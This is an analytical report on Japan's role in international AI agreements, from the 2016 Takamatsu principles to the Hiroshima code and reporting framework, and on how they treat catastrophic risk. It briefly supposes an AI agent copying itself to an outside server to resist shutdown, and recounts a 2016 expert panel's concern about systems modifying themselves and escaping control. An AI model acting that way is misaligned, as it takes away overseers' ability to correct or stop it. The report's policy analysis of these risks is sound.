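# Frontier and catastrophic AI risk in Japan-led international agreements, from Takamatsu (2016) to the Hiroshima process

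## The instruments and the risks in question

Japan has chaired the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, or the larger G20 three times since 2016, and each time it put artificial intelligence on the agenda. At Takamatsu in 2016 it circulated eight principles for AI research. In 2019 it chaired the meetings at which the G20 took up a set of AI principles. In 2023 it began the Hiroshima process, G7 work on advanced AI that led to a voluntary code of conduct for the organisations developing it. A group of supporting countries and a public questionnaire for companies followed. None of this is legally binding, and most of it concerns privacy, fairness, transparency and growth. This report covers only how these texts treat the gravest dangers of the most capable systems, and what Japan has done about those dangers since.

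### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was frontier AI when the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, but it no longer is. The Hiroshima texts use a looser phrase, "advanced AI systems". The Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024) gives generative AI as the example, which includes many models that were never near the frontier.

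Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large or irreversible harm, such as mass deaths or lasting loss of human control. An example would be an AI-assisted attack that cut off a country's electricity for weeks in winter. A hiring program that turns away qualified women does real harm, which is a good reason to have fairness rules, but that harm is not catastrophic in this sense.

One catastrophic risk is that AI helps someone obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For example, a person with no laboratory training might ask a model why his culture of a dangerous bacterium keeps dying, and get the right answer. The concern is how much further this gets him than textbooks and a search engine would have.

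Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) might copy itself to an outside server when its operators try to shut it down. Official texts use milder language. A clause added in May 2024 to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls for people to be able to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk "undue harm" or show "undesired behaviour". That wording covers a faulty chatbot as well as an agent that resists shutdown, so it does not by itself show that the drafters had such agents in mind. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil-society group, was more direct. According to its record, *Hiroshima AI Process*, it asked G7 leaders in June 2025 for an obligation to terminate AI systems that evade human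 control.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer sets in advance and at which it must add safeguards or stop. Before training a model, a company might commit that if tests show the model can guide a novice through making a known nerve agent, the company will withhold it until it has filters that withstand determined attempts to bypass them. Setting the level early makes it harder for the company to decide, once the model is built, that the result is acceptable. A rule that requires only good risk management leaves that decision to the developer.

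Soft law consists of agreed principles, codes or guidelines that carry no legal obligation or penalty. The OECD Recommendation on AI is an example. The OECD explains that its Recommendations are not legally binding but represent "a political commitment", and that adhering countries are expected to do their best to follow them. The OECD can also issue Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, but it chose a Recommendation for AI. Japan wanted soft law from the start. *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018), a presentation by an official of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes draft guidelines that a ministry expert group wrote after Takamatsu. Their basic philosophies included sharing the guidelines internationally as "non-binding soft law" and avoiding an excessive burden on developers.

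### How the G7, the G20 and the OECD produce texts

Neither the G7 nor the G20 can make law. The G7 has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members", according to the French foreign ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025). The G20 (2025), in a review of its own work, similarly describes itself as a group without charter, treaty or permanent secretariat that decides by consensus. Its agreements lack the force of international law, and carrying them out depends on each state's political will, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G20 Do?* explains. The OECD, by contrast, is a standing organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, with committees and a register of formal instruments. Its AI Recommendation took about a year. The digital policy committee decided in May 2018 to gather experts, and more than 50 of them held four meetings between September 2018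 and February 2019. The committee approved a draft in March, and the OECD's ministers adopted it on 22 May. The G7, which has no staff of its own, has handed the OECD work that needs this kind of sustained effort.

The lack of a secretariat also gives weight to the presidency, which rotates among the members each year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?*, the presiding country sets the summit's agenda. It also hosts the ministerial and technical meetings, pays for them and decides which outside countries to invite. The leaders' personal envoys (sherpas) negotiate the final declaration beforehand, and the chair may well circulate the drafts. ANSA's *G7* (2017) reported that during the 2017 Taormina summit, French officials said the Italian presidency was still preparing the final document through "informal contacts".

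The chair can even choose what kind of text to attempt. In 2025 the United States disagreed sharply with the other members on Ukraine and climate change, and the Canadian hosts preferred separate statements on single topics to one joint communiqué, according to people who spoke to The Japan Times (2025). Canada could choose the format but could not resolve the disagreement. A presidency probably has the most influence over whether a subject comes up and what the first draft says, and much less over which sentences stay in the final text.

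### Timeline

- 29–30 April 2016, Takamatsu: Japan circulates eight principles for AI research and development at a meeting of G7 ministers for information and communication technology.
- June 2019, Tsukuba and Osaka: G20 ministers (8–9 June) and then leaders (28–29 June) endorse the non-binding G20 AI Principles.
- May to December 2023, Hiroshima process: G7 leaders start the process at their May summit and issue a code of conduct with 11 actions on 30 October. Ministers meet again on 1 December to settle the wider policy framework around it.
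- 2 May 2024, Friends Group: Prime Minister Kishida Fumio launches a group of countries that voluntarily support the Hiroshima process.
- 7 February 2025, reporting framework: the OECD opens a questionnaire with which organisations publicly describe how they follow the code.
- 28 May 2026, version 2.0: the OECD releases a simpler questionnaire, meant to draw in smaller firms and companies that use AI models as well as those that build them.

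### What "Japan-led" means for each item

The label "Japan-led" fits these instruments to very different degrees. How much credit or blame Japan deserves for a text depends on whether it proposed the substance, chaired the body that adopted the text, or only started work that others continued.

The Takamatsu proposal of 2016 was Japan's own, and the G7 did not adopt it. Two weeks before the meeting, The Japan Times (2016) reported that Sanae Takaichi, then the internal affairs minister, would present eight AI principles and call for deeper discussion involving bodies such as the OECD. *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, names three documents that the ministers adopted, and the AI principles are not among them. The ministry wrote that "Japan proposed" principles for AI, though it used "we agreed" for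 several other subjects. Its list of the meeting's papers, *Follow up items about documents of the 2016 G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting*, describes the principles as "distributed material".

Two years later Tsuchiya told an international forum that the participating countries had agreed to Takaichi's proposal. The two accounts are compatible, because Takaichi asked for a discussion and the other countries agreed to have one. The handout from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, presents the eight principles under a call to begin talks on an international guideline. The G7 ministers gave Japan some credit for the discussion in an annex to their Turin declaration of September 2017, which refers to "the debate initiated by the 2016 G7 ICT Ministerial in Takamatsu".

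The G20 adopted its AI Principles in 2019 under Japan's chairmanship, using wording from the OECD. Three Japanese ministers chaired the Tsukuba meeting, and the statement adopted there (G20, 2019) describes the principles as non-binding and drawn from the OECD Recommendation, which was then less than three weeks old. The leaders' declaration from Osaka (G20, 2019) repeats both points.

Some people in Japan, including the computer scientist Sakamura in *Recommendations for the G7 Hiroshima Summit*, trace the OECD and G20 principles back to the Takamatsu draft and the discussions that followed. The OECD's own history of its Recommendation begins with a forum it held in 2016 and does not mention Takamatsu. It does mention a 2017 conference in Paris, which Tsuchiya lists as a joint event with the Japanese ministry. Japan therefore took part in the preparations, but the order of events does not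 show that its eight principles shaped the OECD's five. It is more certain that Japan widened the audience for AI principles through the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, none of them OECD members. *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy* (2019), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records the outcome as the first G20 agreement on AI principles.

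Japan has a stronger claim to the Hiroshima process. The G7 launched it at the summit Japan hosted as president, and a Japanese minister, Suzuki Junji, chaired the discussion of it on 1 December 2023, as the *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications records. Japan's roles as convener and chair do not establish whether it wrote the 11 actions.

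Japan created the Friends Group and still runs it. Kishida announced it at an OECD ministerial meeting, after the G7 presidency had passed to Italy. It began with 49 countries and regions, mostly OECD members, according to *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. By March 2026 it had 66, along with 38 partner organisations, according to the *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The ministry co-hosted that meeting in Tokyo with the OECD and the World Bank. The group exists to support guidelines and a code that the G7 had already agreed, so its growth is evidence of Japan's diplomatic reach, but not much evidence of how the code treats severe risks.

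Others took over the lead from Japan on the reporting framework. In 2024 the G7's digital working group, under the Italian presidency, called on the OECD to find ways of monitoring the code. According to the Italian presidency's summary, included in the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the working group oversaw a draft with support from the OECD and advice from companies, academics and civil society. The OECD tested the draft between July and September with 20 organisations from 10 countries, including Japan, and the G7 members received the results on 18 September.

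Canada held the G7 presidency by the time the questionnaire opened in February 2025, and France held it when the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 in Paris. The G7 ministers, meeting in Montréal in December 2025, described the framework as "developed under Italy's 2024 Presidency". Japan can fairly claim the code on which the questions rest, but Italy, the OECD and the G7 members together are mainly responsible for how the questions were designed.

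### Helped or diluted, compared with what

Whether Japan helped or diluted the governance of frontier risk depends on what governments would have agreed without Japan. It helped if the texts address catastrophic risk more fully or sooner than they otherwise would have, and diluted the texts if they address that risk less. A vague clause does not prove dilution, because the alternative may have been no clause at all. Nor does a strong clause show that Japan helped if another government proposed it and would have secured it under any chair.

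The comparison is easier to make in some cases than in others. In 2016 the G7 adopted no AI principles of its own, so the alternative to Japan's proposal was probably nothing, at least that year. For 2019 the alternative can be read directly, because the OECD text came first. In its annex on AI, the G20 (2019) "supports" the OECD's principles for trustworthy AI but only "takes note" of the accompanying recommendations to governments.

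Japan's influence is much harder to judge in 2023. The United States, the European Union and Britain were all working on rules or commitments for the same few companies, and any of them might have produced a G7 text under another chair. The useful evidence is indirect and consists of what the members had already accepted elsewhere, who asked for which passage, and what the G7 did with the subject after Japan left the chair. For instance, the leaders' statement issued under Canada's chair in June 2025 was titled "AI for Prosperity" and dealt mainly with getting businesses to adopt AI. That might suggest that having Japan as chair had helped get risk onto the agenda, but it might equally reflect a change in governments' attitudes between 2023 and 2025, which Japan came to share.

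## Three views of Japan's influence on frontier-risk governance

Japan may have helped the governance of frontier risk, weakened it, or made little difference to it. Only the first view has open supporters, among them Japanese officials, the OECD and several researchers. Critics call the Hiroshima code vague and unenforced, but they blame the G7 or voluntary rules in general, not Japan. Those who link the code to Washington do not call Japan's part unimportant. An argument for either of the other two views therefore has to combine claims that different people made for other purposes.

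### The view that Japan helped

The argument has three premises:

1. In 2023 the United States, the European Union and Japan could agree on voluntary rules for advanced AI or on none at all.
2. The text that Japan steered through the G7 named severe risks, and the leaders welcomed it.
3. Governments and companies have built on that text since, and could still make it firmer.

It follows that frontier-risk governance is further along than it would have been under a less active presidency.

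The G7 members disagreed about regulation. Reuters reported in October 2023 that the EU had been at the forefront of regulating AI, while Japan and the United States had been more hands-off. The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, a binding law, while the US government was relying on voluntary promises from companies. Japan and the United States would probably have refused a G7 text that required legislation, and the EU would have refused one that ruled it out.

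The drafters got around this by making the code, published in Japanese as *高度な AIシステムを開発する組織向けの広島プロセス国際行動規範* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2023), voluntary guidance that each jurisdiction can apply in its own way. Organisations are to follow it while governments work out more lasting or more detailed rules. The EU could accept the code on those terms. Foo reported in *G7 to agree AI code of conduct for companies* (2023) that Věra Jourová, the European Commission's digital chief, had told a forum in Kyoto that a code would act as a bridge until regulation was in place.

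The Government of Japan accepts that the wording is fairly abstract and says this allowed people with different outlooks to agree on it. Matsuo Yutaka, the University of Tokyo professor who chairs the government's AI Strategy Council, considered it "a great achievement" to have made such a text even somewhat specific. He also stressed that the G7 had finished the whole framework within seven months, because the technology was moving so fast.

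Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* (2023) noted that the documents mostly use "broad, conceptual terms" but warn specifically of models that copy themselves and models that help people make biological weapons. These warnings reached the highest level of government when the G7 leaders attached the code to their statement of 30 October 2023. But the Japanese government's own article about the agreement gives them little weight. It praises the agreement's breadth and the speed of the work, and the only AI risk it names is disinformation.

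Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), who both work at Japanese universities, make the most detailed case for the code in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. They argue that soft law can serve as "common guidance" and change what companies do without legal force. A company may follow the code because it considers this good corporate governance, or because it wants to be ready for regulation it expects later. Contracts can refer to the code too. For example, a bank that licenses a model might require its supplier to run the tests the code recommends. A court might also look at the code when deciding whether a developer was careless.

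Habuka and Socol de la Osa then look for ways in which each G7 member could bring the code into its own rules:

- The EU's AI Act requires codes of practice for general-purpose models and gives international standards a role in shaping them, so the EU could refer to the Hiroshima code there.
- Canada could draw on it for the AI bill then before its parliament.
- Britain could use it when updating its guidance on frontier AI safety.
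- The United States could use it in its risk-management standards or in the many AI bills before Congress.
- Japan had already put the Hiroshima principles into its AI Guidelines for Business, which are voluntary. Its ruling party had also outlined a law in February 2024 that would have required developers of powerful models to take seven measures, including third-party checks for vulnerabilities. The code could help to spell out those measures.

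Japan's guidelines were the only one of these routes that a government had taken. The others depended on laws and policies that were unfinished when Habuka and Socol de la Osa wrote in 2024, so their article showed only that the code could become a base for firmer rules.

They also identify the code's main weakness, writing that its "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility", and propose a second version called HCOC 2.0. It would start with a glossary and a clearer way to decide which systems count as advanced, perhaps by the amount of computation involved. It would list typical risks and sort systems by the harm they could do, possibly borrowing the EU's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Companies would publish their transparency reports and share incident information in standard formats. High-risk systems would need certification, with assessments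 before they reached the market and audits afterwards. The new version would also encourage developers to offer ways to settle disputes with people their systems had harmed, and G7 members could consider shifting the burden of proof in such cases. The code would cover governments' own use of AI and might also cover companies that deploy other firms' models.

These changes would make the code considerably firmer, but they are not aimed mainly at catastrophic risk. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggest listing the risks of false outputs, deepfakes, copyright infringement, changes in the job market, environmental damage, bias and loss of privacy. The list is open-ended, but it does not include weapons or loss of control. They also do not propose capability thresholds, though certification before release comes close. Their work is good support for the claim that the code helps the G7 members' rules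 fit together, but weaker support for the claim that Japan helped with frontier risk in particular.

The reporting framework is a better example of others building on the code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as the first international framework for voluntary public reporting on how organisations manage the risks of advanced AI. In *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025) call it imperfect but argue that no other transparency initiative has its structure or as much support from states and companies. They consider the support of the United States and its leading developers particularly important. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* calls the underlying code "a landmark initiative", and the World Economic Forum (2025) credits the Hiroshima process with connecting different national approaches.

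Some in Japan go further. Tokyo College's *AI ガバナンスと透明性レポートの実践に向けて* (2026), a University of Tokyo account of a workshop on the reports, notes that more of the reporting organisations come from Japan than from any other country. The organisers write that it is no exaggeration to say Japan leads international disclosure on AI governance. That is fair as a claim about participation, but the number of reports does not show how many of them deal with dangerous abilities, or how well.

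Supporters can also point to continuity. The Japanese official Iida Yoichi chaired the G7 working group on information technology in 2016, the G20 digital economy talks in 2019 and the Hiroshima process working group in 2023, according to a speaker profile from the conference Asia Tech x Singapore. Iida's timeline of AI principles in *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (2024) starts with the Takamatsu proposal. Long experience of such negotiations may well have helped Japan finish the code so quickly.

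The argument is weakest where it moves from "only a voluntary text was possible" to "only this text was possible", because a voluntary text can still be demanding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in May 2024, less than seven months after the G7 issued the code, 16 developers at a summit in Seoul signed voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. Supporters of the Hiroshima process could reply that companies can promise things that seven governments and the EU could not have agreed to ask of them, or that the G7 text made the Seoul commitments easier to reach. Either reply might be right, but the disagreement between Brussels and Washington over legislation does not by itself explain why the code is so general.

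### The view that Japan diluted it

The premises of this argument are:

1. The code sets severe risks among many other aims and contains no capability thresholds.
2. Nobody checks whether an organisation does what the code asks.
3. Japan has sought the widest possible support for the process, and wide support is easier to win for a text that demands little.
4. Governments and companies that support the process can present themselves as dealing with AI risk, which eases the pressure on them to accept real constraints.

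On this view, frontier-risk governance is weaker than it would have been if the G7 had produced nothing in 2023 or had held out for something more demanding. This could have happened without anyone involved intending it.

Critics complained about the code's content within days of its release. *The G7 AI Guidelines* (2023), by the consultancy Forrester, was subtitled "Long On Good Intentions, Short On Detail And Substance" and judged that the G7 had added only incrementally to the OECD principles. The code's 11 actions range from testing models for risks to watermarking, technical standards, data protection and research on climate change. An organisation could make good progress on most of them without testing a model for dangerous abilities. CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* (2024) was friendlier in tone but also concluded that the remaining work was to turn high-level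 principles into concrete practices.

The absence of checks has drawn the most criticism. Da Mota and colleagues point out that an organisation that completes the questionnaire receives recognition under the Hiroshima brand even if its facts are wrong or its risk management is poor. According to the website, the brand is not an endorsement, but da Mota and colleagues still think it gives companies a reason to take part. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) call the framework "a significant advancement" and find it valuable to the companies that use it. But they warn that people may come to regard the reports as a compliance or public-relations exercise unless outsiders can see how companies carry out the practices they describe.

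Companies have also promised less than the phrase "code of conduct" might suggest. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that they have not signed the G7 code as they did some national commitments, but adds that the code may become a basis for global agreement. At the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the AI researcher Sara Hooker told MLex, a regulatory news service, that she doubted how actionable voluntary commitments would be in the long term, though she saw some value in asking every developer the same questions.

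The evidence on widening membership is thinner. When Kishida launched the Friends Group in May 2024, he said that "we must also confront the dark side of AI", and gave disinformation as his example. GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the dark side of AI* (2024) observed that the details were "a bit lacking". Two months earlier, under Italy's presidency, the G7's *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)* (2024) had reaffirmed the code and linked it to closing digital divides and helping developing countries share in the benefits of AI. Many supporting countries probably care more about these worthwhile aims than about biological weapons. It is plausible that attention to severe risk shrank as the audience grew. But the text of the code stayed the same, so any dilution happened in speeches and programmes.

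CAIDP is the most openly dissatisfied group. Its president, Merve Hickok, and founder, Marc Rotenberg, wrote to the G7 leaders in June 2025, arguing that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights and asking for enforceable laws. But they also described the Hiroshima process as "critical progress", and CAIDP belongs to its group of partners. Da Mota and colleagues also want to strengthen the process. They want governments to require developers to submit reports, and a council to assess the reports.

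These criticisms strongly support the first two premises, about content and checking, but they barely support the claim that the process reduced pressure for firmer rules, on which the dilution argument depends. If the G7 had issued nothing in October 2023, the companies would still not have faced binding international rules. To show harm, a critic would need a case in which the code replaced something better, such as a government dropping a planned law on frontier models and citing the code as the reason. The critic would also need to show that Japan in particular was responsible. Japan has preferred soft law since 2016, but the United States also preferred it in 2023, and Japan could hardly have imposed binding rules on an unwilling American government.

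### The view that Japan made little difference

On this view both credit and blame belong mostly to others:

1. Leading American companies had already made commitments on AI safety before the G7 agreed its code, and the United States intended to use the Hiroshima process to spread them.
2. The code therefore contains little that another presidency would not have produced from the same material.
3. The process has lost urgency since 2024 because governments in general, above all the American one, lost interest in regulating frontier AI.

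If these premises hold, both the content of the code and its later fortunes would have been much the same without Japan.

The most direct support for the first premise comes from the American government. In July 2023, a week after President Biden announced the companies' commitments, his secretaries of state and commerce, Blinken and Raimondo, wrote in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly* (2023) that the United States would work through "the Japan-led Hiroshima Process to expand and internationalise these commitments". They added that G7 action could inform an international code of conduct. They described the commitments as a starting point for limiting near-term risks, and looked forward to the British AI safety summit when discussing longer-term ones. So they do not seem to have regarded the G7 as the main place to deal with the most extreme dangers.

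At least one of the companies, Inflection AI, saw the result in the same way. The American developer had signed the July commitments, and it welcomed the code on the day the G7 issued it. It wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct for developing advanced AI* (2023) that the code "builds on existing commitments, like those made at the White House", and put them into effect beyond the United States. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) notes that leading developers also advised on the reporting framework.

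The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) describes the guiding principles, on which the code is based, as "jointly developed by the EU with the other G7 members". This claim weakens the idea that everything came from Washington, but it doesn't show that Japan contributed more.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from the code's main defenders. Habuka and Socol de la Osa compare the code with the policies of the G7 members and find a large overlap. They write that the guiding principles "closely mirror" approaches the members were already exploring at home. They see this as a strength because countries will find it easier to coordinate around a text that resembles their own rules. But the overlap also limits how much the code can have changed what governments do.

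The third premise concerns what happened next. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, saw the limited attention to frontier safety at the G7's June 2025 summit as part of "a broader global shift". By then the EU had withdrawn a proposed AI liability law and was considering delaying parts of the AI Act. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart had dropped the word "safety" from its name. Shamir and Khullar suggest that the rapid progress of AI may have been one cause, since it led governments to compete over the benefits. They describe Japan as one of several countries with an interest in cooperation and give it no special part in the change.

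Passing commitments on can matter, which is a difficulty for this argument. In July 2023 the commitments were promises by American companies to their own government. By the end of October, on this view, they had become part of a text that the EU, Japan, Canada and Britain also supported, and dozens of other countries later joined the Friends Group. If a later American government lost interest in the original promises, other governments could still refer to the text. Whether that is an achievement depends on whether any of them used it. Blinken and Raimondo also wrote before the G7 had negotiated the code. Their article is good evidence of what Washington wanted, but not of how far the other members changed the text or which of them argued for the passages on severe risk.

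### Where the views part

All three views are compatible with the claims that the code is voluntary, that it mentions severe risks, and that it would be more useful if it were more specific. They differ on five points, and on each, the evidence could favour one view over the others.

Choosing between the three views depends partly on how early and how seriously Japan raised severe risk. Iida's timeline suggests an unbroken interest in AI rules since 2016, but that interest need not have extended to catastrophic risk. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* traces Japanese attention to AI risks to the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and finds that the government's summary of AI issues in 2023 differed from its earlier strategies by concentrating on the risks of generative AI. If the Takamatsu proposal and later drafts already dealt with systems that people cannot control, and Japan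 pressed the point on others, that would favour the view that Japan helped. If Japan raised such dangers early but dropped them to win wider agreement, that would favour the dilution view. If severe risk entered Japanese proposals only after the Americans and British had taken it up, Japan probably made little difference.

**Origins of the code's wording.** Comparing the code with earlier American documents can show where its wording came from. Close matches in the passages on weapons and self-replication would favour the view that Japan mostly passed on the work of others. Passages on severe risk that have no earlier source, or that Japan kept in against opposition, would favour the view that it helped. Evidence for dilution would have to include a stronger earlier version with requirements that G7 negotiators softened or removed under Japan's chairmanship. Wording alone cannot fully settle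 the question, because a chair can defend a sentence that someone else wrote.

The three views differ on whether the code encouraged firmer rules, displaced them, or had little effect. Its drafters presented it as guidance for the period before governments had more lasting rules, so it should have led to such rules. Laws or official standards that adopt its provisions on severe risk would support the view that Japan helped, particularly if the officials responsible credited the code. A government that cited the code as a reason not to legislate would support the view that Japan diluted governance. If the EU adopted binding rules and the United States did without them, each for its own reasons, the code made little difference. Japan is a useful test because its ruling party outlined binding duties for developers of powerful models in 2024, and the AI Promotion Act followed in 2025.

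**Whether firms changed.** In a 2025 announcement, which the European American Chamber of Commerce (EACCNY) reprinted as *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, the OECD credits leading developers with "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, but this does not show that the Hiroshima process caused those steps. A developer introducing a new test or safeguard to meet the code would be evidence that Japan helped, as would customers and investors using the reports to demand one. If companies did the same things before and after, and their reports repeat policies they had already published for other reasons, that would fit the view that Japan made little difference. To support the dilution view, a critic would have to find companies using their participation to resist stricter demands. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies explain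 how their practices have changed over time and whether the framework was the reason, which would make Japan's influence much easier to judge.

**Whether promotion weakened Japan's stance.** A country can promote AI and still take severe risks seriously, and Matsuo described Japan in 2024 as between those who promote AI and those who lean towards regulation. CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* (2025) suggests that the government could use Hiroshima reports when it investigates advanced models under the AI Promotion Act, although officials would avoid demanding too much from companies. If the government uses the reports this way and asks about dangerous abilities, its promotion policy will have done little to weaken the process. Promotion is more likely to have weakened Japan's stance if Japan dropped severe risk from its work with the Friends Group or opposed stronger language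 that other countries wanted. Japan was following a wider trend if its priorities changed only after those of the United States and Europe, and by about as much, but it bears more of the responsibility if they changed earlier or further.

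## Dangerous AI in Japan's proposals from 2016 to 2019

The eight AI principles that Japan took to Takamatsu in April 2016 included one on human control, and the experts behind them had considered machines that might escape it. When the G20 endorsed its AI Principles under Japan's chairmanship in 2019, none was devoted to control. Japan had already softened the wording on control in 2017, while the text was still Japan's alone, so the involvement of more countries does not fully explain the change.

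### The eight principles of 2016

The Takamatsu proposal, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposed Principles in "AI R&D Guideline"*, fits on one page and takes the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security as a reference. The principles apply to "AI network systems", meaning information and communication networks that have AI among their components. In plainer words, they are:

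- **Transparency:** people can explain and verify what the system does.
- **User assistance:** the system helps its users and gives them suitable opportunities to choose.
- **Controllability:** humans can control the system.
- **Security:** the system is robust and dependable.
- **Safety:** the system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties.
- **Privacy:** the system does not infringe the privacy of users and third parties.
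- **Ethics:** researchers respect human dignity and individual autonomy.
- **Accountability:** researchers and developers answer to users and others with a stake in the system.

The duties differed in strength. The wording for controllability was "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans", and the wording for transparency and security also began with "ensuring". The wording for safety, privacy and user assistance began with "giving consideration". On paper, keeping AI under human control was therefore a firmer duty than preventing injuries. One possible reason is that a carmaker can promise a way to stop its self-driving car, but not that the car will never hit anyone.

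The controllability principle leaves open which humans should have control and what they should be able to do. Suppose a taxi company can halt all its driverless cars from a control room, but a passenger cannot stop the car she is in. The principle does not specify whether the company's control is enough.

The safety principle protects third parties as well as users, so read literally, it would cover people killed by a weapon that an AI system had helped someone build. It was probably written with physical accidents in mind, since the notes on it recommend designing programs with people's safety in mind and keeping inherently dangerous features to the minimum necessary. The wording also doesn't distinguish harms by scale, so the same duty of consideration would apply to a pedestrian's broken leg and a city's loss of drinking water.

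### What the G7 ministers adopted

Japan circulated these principles as the host, but the ministers did not adopt them. The joint declaration they adopted (G7, 2016) mentions AI in one of its 34 numbered paragraphs. Paragraph 27 lists AI with the Internet of Things, big data, 5G and robotics as an emerging technology whose development the ministers wanted to encourage. They planned to take account of "the broader societal and economic implications" of such technologies while remaining neutral between them. The declaration contains nothing about controlling AI or accidents it might cause.

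An annex went a little further and mentioned discussion and information-sharing on future principles for developing networked AI, according to ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議's *ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* (2016), a report by the ministry's expert panel on AI networking. Japan therefore got the topic into an adopted text, but not its own proposals.

The other governments seem to have had no objections, but different priorities. After the first day of the meeting, Sanae Takaichi said she had general support for further discussion, The Japan Times reported. In the transcript in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), the heads of the seven other delegations each made a statement, mostly about internet access and the free flow of data, and none of the statements mentioned AI. Britain's minister, Ed Vaizey, discussed it only when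 a reporter asked him about the eight principles. He called Japan's approach "very sensible" and said Britain would like to help refine the principles.

Takaichi, who has since become prime minister, did not dwell on the dangers of AI at the press conference. She repeated the prediction that AI would one day match human intelligence, and concluded that the G7 should make sure AI contributed to human prosperity. She publicly asked for a discussion about principles but did not press the case for human control, though she may have been blunter in the closed sessions.

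Press coverage before the meeting had suggested tougher rules. In *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016), The Nation reported that Japan wanted international rules with which developers "will have to comply". The rules would require that people be able to stop a program that got out of control and "correct wrong trains of thought". The day before, the ministry's panel had published recommendations in which it asked only for a framework for international reference, modelled on the OECD's non-binding guidelines, so Japan probably did not water down a binding plan before the ministers met.

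### Runaway machines or faulty networks

Those recommendations are in ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議's *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* (2016), the panel's interim report of 15 April and the source of the eight principles. The ministry had set up the panel in February. Its members included engineers, lawyers, economists and philosophers. One member, Matsuo Yutaka, later chaired the government's AI Strategy Council. The members worried about both runaway machines and faulty networks, but at first expected the two problems to arise at very different times.

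The panel divided the future into four stages. In the first, AI systems work separately, and the dangers include cyberattacks, crashes of self-driving cars and crimes using AI-assisted malware. In the second, the systems coordinate with one another, and a mixture of different programs on one network might do something nobody intended. In the third, AI extends people's physical and mental abilities, partly through direct links to the brain. In the fourth, AI is everywhere and serves people like a capable butler. The panel expected the people in charge to lose control of highly autonomous systems only at this last stage.

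The panel also distinguished predictable risks, such as drone accidents, from uncertain risks, whose likelihood or scale nobody can estimate well. Its example of an uncertain risk was humanity losing control over AI network systems. It recommended working through several scenarios for such risks rather than waiting, so that governments and developers could respond quickly. It also considered the precautionary principle, under which governments act against serious or irreversible harm before the science is settled. But it noted the objection that preventing one risk can create another, and left the matter for further study.

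The panel's notes on controllability bring the two worries together. They ask developers to assess three ways in which a system might stop working as intended:

1. Many different AI systems on a network interact in unexpected ways.
2. A user or an outsider modifies a system.
3. A system modifies itself.

An example of the first would be two banks' trading programs that respond to each other's sales and drive a price down within seconds. Neither program has escaped human control, and ordinary engineering might prevent the price drop. Self-modification is closer to the fear of AI escaping control, because a system that rewrites its own program may no longer have the limits its developers built in.

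The remedies the panel wanted to explore came largely from writing about far more powerful AI. Developers might restrict a system's access to the internet and the outside world, limit its abilities, or build in an emergency stop. They might also shape what the system aims at through its goals, rules and training rewards. The panel's footnotes cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) for both approaches. The book examines how machines much more intelligent than people might escape control, so the idea of catastrophic loss of control was clearly present in the preparation of the Takamatsu proposal. But the one-page handout contained none of this detail, and a minister who read only the handout could easily have taken "controllability" to mean reliable software.

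The ministry's experts did not think such machines were close. An earlier study group had discussed the "singularity", the moment when AI might begin to improve itself at an accelerating rate, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted for 2045. The group's main view was that by 2045 AI would outdo people in some respects but would not match them in everything that depends on having a body and living in society. It thought AI could surpass human beings over a longer period. The panel repeated this conclusion in 2016, taking runaway AI seriously as a possibility for the second half of the century.

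### The risk scenarios of June 2016

In its full report of 20 June, the panel tried the scenario method on robots, because it is easier to picture what a physical machine might do wrong. A summary of the report lists 20 scenarios, with estimates of when each might happen, how likely it is and how much harm it would do.

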